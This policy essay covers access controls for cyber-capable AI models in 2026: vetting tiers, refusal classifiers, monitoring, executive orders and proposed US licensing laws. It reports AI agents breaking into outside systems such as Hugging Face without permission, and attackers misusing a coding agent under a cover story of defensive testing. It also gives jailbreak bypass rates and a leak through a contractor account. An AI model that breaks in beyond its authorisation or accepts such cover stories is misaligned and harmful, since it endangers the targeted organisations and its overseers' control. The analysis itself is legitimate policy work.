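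UK AISI runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack through many connected steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. It would take a human expert about twenty hours, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an academic paper on dependence on foreign AI. Anthropic's May update noted that UK AISI had reported Mythos Preview as the first model to complete both of its ranges. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that no public model could finish a simulated attack on a company, though the best got more than halfway.

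These results are good evidence that an unguarded model of this kind should not be open to everyone. They are weaker evidence about real attacks, because the simulated company was poorly defended. They also do not show that a developer has to withhold the whole model, since GPT-5.5 completed the range too and OpenAI sold it to the public with safeguards.

**Eligibility rules.** Anthropic initially chose partners itself, but switched to published criteria in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals, including volunteer maintainers. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and exploit development, and only organisations can apply. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids or flight software, and Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government. Glasswing's members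 moved into this top tier.

A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show a recent piece of work. Rules like these favour applicants with paperwork, so they can reject a competent newcomer and admit a well-documented firm with one dishonest employee. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are already taking longer than its two-week target. Wrongful exclusion shows up in delays like this and in complaints, but wrongful admission may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model.

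To verify identity, Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also requires individual Daybreak users to sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to access an account. Organisations can instead attest that their staff use phishing-resistant sign-in methods, according to SecurityBrief UK.

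None of this stops a real customer from lending out the account or misusing it. A front company with genuine registration papers could also pass. Signs of abuse would be logins from unexpected places, more users than team members, or work on systems the customer does not own. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access to 25, which also limits how many people it has to monitor.

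**Classifiers and refusals.** Software still checks what users ask after they are admitted. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* explains that a fast classifier in the GPT-5.6 models scans every conversation for signs of biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In the two larger models, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. This classifier can pause the answer and send it to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see it. The trained refusals described above are another safeguard.

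These layers can let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one. On OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, so roughly one attempt in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, before the other layers applied. Testers' reports of new jailbreaks reveal such gaps, as Amazon's did for Fable 5. Excessive blocking is easier to notice, because users complain or go back to an older model. Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

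**Monitoring.** A request can look innocent on its own but suspicious as part of a series. Anthropic therefore keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, though some customers are exempt. At OpenAI, suspicious behaviour can trigger an automated review of the user's other conversations, then a human review.

A plausible cover story can defeat monitoring for a while. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the group had told Anthropic's coding agent that it was helping with defensive security tests. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work against about thirty organisations, and the attackers broke into a small number of them, some before Anthropic detected the campaign. Monitoring can also miss attacks by a developer's own models, a risk that vetting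 customers does not address. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, and OpenAI did not know until a week later.

**Revocation.** Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This blocks further requests, but the customer keeps any exploit they have already saved, and a determined person may return under another name. An attack that uses earlier output is a sign that revocation came too late, and familiar behaviour on a new account is a sign that someone has evaded it. A mistaken revocation takes tools away from an honest security team, possibly in the middle of an incident, so Anthropic has to weigh speed against the risk of error here too.

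### A gate for biology

Anthropic uses the same design for life sciences research. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Claude Mythos 5.2, has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas of biology. Researchers can apply for the less restricted version through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, the public version, scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The average loss is small, but it doesn't show how much a scientist who studies only a dangerous virus would lose. Anthropic gives a score for Mythos 5.2 (85.1%) but none for Fable 5.2 on designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, which matters for new drugs.

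The reasons for gating are also somewhat different in biology. A software company can use a few months' lead to find a flaw and send a patch to millions of machines. No one can protect people from a new pathogen in the same way, so restricting access to biological capabilities has to work mainly by keeping them from dangerous users for as long as possible.

### The case for differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues for giving defenders earlier or better access to new AI abilities, which it calls differential access. An attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while a defender has to find many, repair them and get the repairs installed. If both sides receive a new ability on the same day, the attacker can often use it first. The institute proposes stricter controls as abilities become more dangerous, from promoting wide use, through managed access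 for selected users, to denial by default. Defenders keep their priority even under denial by default.

The argument depends on defenders having enough time to use their lead. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. The first weeks produced 75 patches for 530 reported flaws, so defenders could easily spend much of that time on paperwork and repairs. In that case, more money and staff for patching would do more good than adding more people who can find flaws. But Anthropic's first commitments put far more into the use of its own model, with up to $100 million in credits, than into donations, which totaled $4 million.

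### Who is left outside

The launch partners were mostly very large technology companies. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them at the time. A rule that favours targets whose failure would hurt 100 million people by design leaves out smaller targets such as regional hospitals.

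Anthropic's best reply is that repairing shared software protects everyone who installs the update. A hospital, for example, gets a safer Firefox without using Mythos. But such updates don't fix flaws in the hospital's own network, such as an old, misconfigured server. Security firms can get separate permission to use Claude for clients, who receive only finished work that the firm's staff have checked. For a hospital with no security team, such a service is probably more useful than its own account.

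Small maintainers are also better off than they were in April. They can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models and has a two-day target for decisions. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). But moving from invited partners to open applications took six months, and volunteers still need free time to make the fixes.

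Foreign utilities have a harder problem, because their access depends on the US government as well as on a company. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that for a state without its own frontier developer, such access is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days. The June order supports their argument. Anthropic cannot remove that risk by widening its criteria.

### Private companies as gatekeepers

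Access to Mythos gives a security firm an advantage over rivals without it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Several launch partners also do business with Anthropic, whose model runs on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. There is no public evidence that this influenced the choice of partners, and a list of the most important software companies would include those three anyway. But a rejected competitor had no published standard for checking Anthropic's decision.

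Defenders of the arrangement can fairly say of its first weeks that somebody had to choose quickly and that Anthropic knew the model best. Those arguments are less persuasive for a permanent arrangement, partly because a company's view of what is safe can change fast. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. On 9 June it released Fable 5. The work on safeguards may have been nearly finished by 2 June, and outside bodies had tested the result, but readers of the first statement could not have guessed that a public launch was a week away.

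Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. The criteria Anthropic published in October are a more immediate improvement, because rejected applicants can now see what evidence is missing and reapply after seven days. OpenAI says it weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. These considerations are reasonable but too general for applicants to predict its decision.

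### Leaks

Between the April launch and the June expansion, members of a group on the chat service Discord reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview by guessing its web address from the way Anthropic names its models and using a contractor's access. If the report is right, the weak point was ordinary security around a contractor's account, which the vetting of partners does not cover, and the group needed neither a jailbreak nor a stolen copy of the weights.

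An intrusion of this kind is still much less serious than theft of the weights, because Anthropic could cut off the intruders' access, leaving them with only the answers they had saved.

Admitting more small defenders would address their exclusion but increase the risk of leaks, which grows with every organisation admitted. The October tiers are a sensible compromise because Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users with Defense Access, where the safeguards remain tighter, and caps the numbers in the tiers where a stolen account would do the most damage.

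## Government review before release: Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order invited AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before anyone else got them. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after further government tests. Critics on the left and the right say this amounts to licensing, while the White House denies that it approves releases.

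### The text of the order

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the review on these terms:

| Question | Under the order | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| What is a "covered frontier model"? | A model whose "advanced cyber capabilities" reach a threshold on classified tests | The tests and the threshold |
| Who sets the threshold? | The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | Whether a developer can contest the result |
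| How long does the government have the model first? | Up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners" | How long those partners have it before the public does |
| Who is a "trusted partner"? | An organisation that the developer and the government choose together for early access, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure | The qualifications, and who decides if the two disagree |
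| Does a developer need a licence? | Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | Whether officials may use other laws |

The definition covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside it. The NSA, the main US electronic spying agency, has staff who can judge cyberattacks. It also has good reason to keep its tests secret, since developers could train their models on published ones. But developers cannot work out whether their next model will meet a secret threshold. The order partly addresses this by letting them ask while a model is still in development.

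The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The public could therefore wait 30 days plus however long the partner stage lasts, and the order sets no limit on that stage.

The licensing clause is also narrower than it sounds. It prevents officials from using section 3 as authority for a licence, but not from using another law, as Commerce did ten days later when it applied export controls to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, describes a "stark contradiction" between the clause and the administration's actions. The export order went against the spirit of the clause, though probably not its wording.

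Before Trump signed the order, officials argued over how voluntary the scheme should be. The dispute delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that only one deadline had changed, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the final order as voluntary in form but noted that it was this administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

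### GPT-5.6 goes through the review

By 26 June OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on 24 June with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

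OpenAI's own tests partly support that comparison. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

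The restriction also applied to the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, so withholding Terra looks hard to justify on grounds of marginal risk. However, OpenAI reported that all three models improved strongly at cyber tasks when they had more time to reason, which is some reason to include the smaller ones.

It is less clear who chose the 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it chose them itself and only told officials who they were. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) likewise reported in Fortune that customers needed government clearance.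 These press accounts suggest that officials had a veto.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. It accepted the limits as the quickest route to a broad release while the administration worked out its permanent procedure.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI announced that night that it would release the model publicly, and it began expanding the preview worldwide (Engadget, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*). The public release followed two days later.

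The government therefore saw GPT-5.6 about a month before the selected partners received it, and the partners had it thirteen days before everyone else. This closely follows the pattern in the executive order, even though the agencies had until early August to design the framework and no one had announced a threshold for covered models.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned on 30 June that such limits threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Thirteen days is probably too short for OpenAI to have lost much business. Repeated delays of unknown length would do more commercial damage, because a developer could no longer promise its customers a launch date.

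### Gold Eagle and the choice of recipients

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with AI companies, security firms, banks and utilities.

Gold Eagle is meant to deal with backlogs of unpatched flaws like the one Project Glasswing produced. An official quoted in Gold's (2026) *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* said it would stop organisations from duplicating work on the same flaws. Engineers from industry and government would confirm which flaws were real, rank them and fix them. They would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for more, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI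 Cybersecurity Defenses*.

The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called such promises overblown but said the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* pointed out in July that the main legal protections for companies that share security information with the government were authorised only until 30 September. Without those protections, companies such as banks have less reason to disclose their weaknesses.

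On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Constantin's account of the report, the administration exercised this control through Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary.

The published rules do not give Gold Eagle that role. National Law Review describes it as separate from the review of frontier models and free of any licensing requirement. The nearest basis is the clause under which developers and officials choose trusted partners together, and the framework for it was still unfinished in July. The report relies on two anonymous sources, but it is plausible because officials had just approved the first users of GPT-5.6 in much the same way.

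### The framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders could not tell from the public record which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

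Which models are covered depends on whether the threshold is fixed or rises with the best available model. If the NSA fixed it at the level of Mythos Preview, many models could soon exceed it as other companies catch up, and the government would have to review routine releases. If it rises, an ability that justified a review in June might not trigger one a year later. Developers also need to know whether a modest update to a covered model restarts the 30 days.

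A company that isn't allowed to read the framework cannot prepare for it. Large developers with staff in Washington can ask officials what they want, but a start-up may not know whom to ask. Whether the framework allows sharing with foreign governments matters most to testing bodies such as UK AISI, which helped test Fable 5 before its launch. If it doesn't, an ally's experts might not see a model until its public release and so could not warn of a flaw in its safeguards before then.

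Four days before Conner's article, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed two changes. The first was to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while cleared government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper argued that no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

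That would reduce developers' influence more than the government's. The centres work under contract to the Pentagon, which was in court with Anthropic over a separate dispute. The centres could catch technical errors but would be poorly placed to challenge a political decision. Adding an assessor would also take time, as the Federation acknowledges.

The second proposal was for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This looks easier and more urgent. Anthropic published rules for its own vetted users in October, so it is possible to explain who qualifies without revealing a classified test. Public rules would also help guard against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give one party's national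 committee early access before an election and refuse the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if the criteria were secret.

### Request or licence?

OpenAI did not legally need permission to release GPT-5.6. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". The legal journal Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed compulsory licensing without a statute authorizing it, and that the courts would have stopped any attempt.

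The courts can help a developer only if it refuses to delay a release and then faces government action it can challenge, because a company that agrees to wait has no dispute for a judge to decide. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Refusing also looked dangerous, because the administration said the June export order had followed a refusal. The Center for American Progress calls that order an implicit threat to every later model. A commentator at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion on 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). He said he had predicted when Trump signed the executive order that it would create a "de facto involuntary" approval system.

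OpenAI was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of similar treatment does not explain all of its cooperation. OpenAI's launch statement also cited the company's own uncertainty about misuse as a reason for releasing the model in phases. But Altman posted that day that the company had been planning an "open access launch" and called the change "bad news". The request therefore changed the public release date and the list of first customers, against the company's stated preference.

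The review worked like a licence for GPT-5.6, although the official's denial was legally correct. It is less certain that every developer now faces the same system, because the evidence covers only one release, the report about partner lists is anonymous, and the framework is secret. The critics' case would be much weaker if a developer released a covered model over the government's objection and suffered no consequences.

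An ordinary licensing system would at least have public criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to grant that power with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Bills already before Congress would enact parts of such a system.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

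On 29 September, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord followed a series of incidents in which models under test had reached outside systems without permission. The accord concerns how companies supervise their own models and gives the government no say over who may use them.

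Each company promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems,
2. an internal team that checks these controls and gets problems fixed,
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both.

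Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Crowell & Moring thought the White House had apparently turned away from the government scrutiny it ordered in June (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). But the accord did not repeal the June order, so a developer can face both a secret government review and its own auditor. On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

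Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

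Under these dates, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will check. Because the deadline is only for hiring the auditor, a board that meets in January may have no outside findings to discuss.

An auditor with good access could still stage a model's escape from a test environment and time how long the company takes to notice. This test would be valuable at OpenAI because it was late to discover the Hugging Face break-in. The auditor could also check whether anyone followed up on a sample of past alerts, or compare the list of approved users with the accounts that actually have looser safeguards.

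These checks show whether a control works as the company intended, but not whether it is strict enough, because each company may set its own standard. They also cannot rule out a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for. A voluntary auditor depends on the company for access. If the company withholds a model in development, the auditor can complain to the board or resign, but cannot compel disclosure or stop a release.

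Comparing companies will be hard too. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's clean report may rest on much easier tests than another's. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could reduce this problem. But under the four layers, the findings go to the company's own board and the company has no duty to publish them, so a hospital or a foreign government choosing between two models may never see either report.

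## Licensing by statute: the bills before the US Congress

The White House accord and the review under Executive Order 14409 are both voluntary, and for the June 2026 order against Anthropic the government had to fall back on export law. Members of Congress want to replace these arrangements with a statute. Four designs cover most of the range:

- The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model.
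- A Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators had published no text by mid-September.
- A draft that Anthropic has circulated would allow only a federal judge to suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*
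- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make companies get authorisation before they develop or distribute certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Of the four, the Sanders–Casar bill is the clearest case of licensing, because a developer would need permission first.

### The 2023 proposals

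On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee and proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition.

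*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gave the fullest early argument for regulation of this kind. It identified three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and a model's abilities can spread quickly to many people. The paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. The means it considered included requiring a licence to release a model, and perhaps to develop one.

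None of these proposals became law. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their current AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Permission before release and power to stop

A licensing rule keeps an AI model off the market until an authority approves it, just as an American drug company needs approval before it sells a new medicine. A power to stop lets the model go on sale unless an authority intervenes, much as a carmaker sells a new car and may later have to recall it.

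Under a licensing system, an applicant must satisfy the regulator that its model is safe enough, and loses sales while waiting for a decision. A regulator that only has the power to stop a model must find the danger and justify an order while the model stays in use. Licensing is therefore more likely to hold back a harmless model, and a power to stop is more likely to be used too late.

If the government acts late, the damage is smaller with a hosted model than with published weights, because no order can recall weights once they are out. The case for requiring permission in advance is therefore much stronger for open-weight models.

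Some dangers also arise before release. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began in such a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) indicates.

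### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it by the time of release and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

Larger companies would have more duties. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check that it had done so. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it would also need an independent verification organisation, which would check whether the plan was good enough as well as whether the company followed it, and assess at least every six months whether the company's controls were adequate.

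The Commerce Department would license these verification organisations, though not the models. Large developers would have to register with the department and pay a fee, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a registration because a model looks dangerous.

The bill's main power over access is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

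- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available,
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
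2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
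4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

Anyone who breaks an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each violation, and each day of the breach would count as a new violation. Wilful violations could bring ten years in prison.

The procedure provides much of what the June order lacked, including reasons, an expiry date, conditions for lifting the order and notice to Congress within three days. The Secretary could also limit an order to certain users or purposes.

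Under the FRONTIER Act, however, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A restriction as short as the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence. The official who issued the order would also decide the hearing about it. Because only the developer can ask for a hearing, a customer like Legion LegalTech would have no quick way to object.

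The bill also excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is not an AI model. Anthropic's June comparison of Fable 5 with rival models would not fit this exception. The company might still argue that help any public chatbot gives is "publicly available", and a court would have to decide whether the two clauses allow that.

Another clause would stop officials, including the president, from using any other law to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is aimed at actions like the June order, but whether it applies depends on the government's stated or actual reason for acting. Lutnick's letter relied partly on the danger that foreign military-intelligence services would get the models. Commerce could argue that this danger is separate from catastrophic risk and that export law still applies.

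States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could receive the developers' reports and sue over violations of the federal duties.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

The Senate draft would place AI developers under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer for proof of its precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government could block the release of some models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also prevent states from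 enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". If "reasonable" meant doing what other leading companies do, the industry would largely set its own standard. If the Commerce Department could define the term, it could turn the duty into something close to a licence by demanding proof before each release. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

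Anthropic's draft uses almost the same measure of harm as the FRONTIER Act, but a judge would decide whether to suspend a model. Evaluators from a Commerce Department registry could examine the companies' models, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to inform Commerce, which could then ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend it. The law would also override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

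If a judge had to approve a suspension, the official who wants it would no longer be the one approving it. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when a case is urgent, so the usual worry that courts are slow is less serious here. Judges have less technical knowledge than a testing body, so much would depend on the evaluator's report and on how strictly the judge read "imminent".

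The draft would also protect its author, Anthropic. Had it been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge that Amazon's bypass threatened dozens of lives or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic could have replied that its small Haiku model reproduced the same exploit. On the public evidence, the government would probably have lost. That may be the right outcome for a narrow bypass, but the same rule could protect a model while officials were still gathering evidence of a serious one.

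### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced models until a federal agency exists to protect the public. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would then authorise companies to develop or distribute qualifying models. It would also inspect the models and approve them before deployment, and could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

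People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their authorisation, and the government could seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation.

The bill's definition of superintelligence may be broader than the word suggests. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Judging by UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview can already at least enter secured systems without permission. If one such ability were enough, the permanent ban would apply to models that vetted security teams use today, but if a model had to meet most or all of the criteria, the ban would mainly affect future systems.

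### One invented model under each bill

Suppose an American company trains a model called Kestrel with 3 × 10^25 operations. Kestrel is very good at cyberattacks, but nobody has yet used it in one. The company wants to sell hosted access to the public.

| Design | Who could keep Kestrel off the market | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody, under this Act | The company can release it |
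| Senate draft | The federal government, subject to a court challenge | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The company can probably release it and keep selling it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The new department, or the ban itself | The company cannot release it without approval, and perhaps not at all |

Kestrel's training compute is less than a third of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the company would not have to publish a safety report on it, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order. The Act would cover Kestrel only if the company trained it for more than 7 × 10^25 further operations. But the Act's clause against using other laws protects only models above the threshold, so Commerce could still try another export order against Kestrel.

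The Senate draft applies to models with the most advanced capabilities, which could include Kestrel. The developer of a covered model would have to show reasonable precautions and might face government testing before release. But Cruz has described the talks as about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those, it would not cover a model that is very good at hacking.

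To have Kestrel suspended under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would need evidence that an attack on the required scale was imminent, such as signs that a hostile group had broken the safeguards and was preparing to hit a power grid. Kestrel's skill alone would not be enough, and without an incident or a known plan, a judge would have little reason to act.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company developing Kestrel would first have to wait for the pause to end. If the licensing threshold is 10^25 operations, the company would then need authorisation to develop the model and approval to deploy it. The permanent ban might also cover Kestrel because of its hacking ability.

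The European Union's AI Act would already cover Kestrel. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it does not need a licence to start selling the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict access, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

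The company could therefore sell Kestrel in Europe on the first day, as it could under the FRONTIER Act, but European regulators would know about the model and could act without waiting for an incident. The EU's combination of a low threshold for scrutiny and a power to stop a model suits one like Kestrel better than the FRONTIER Act does, because the danger comes from what the model can do rather than from its size.

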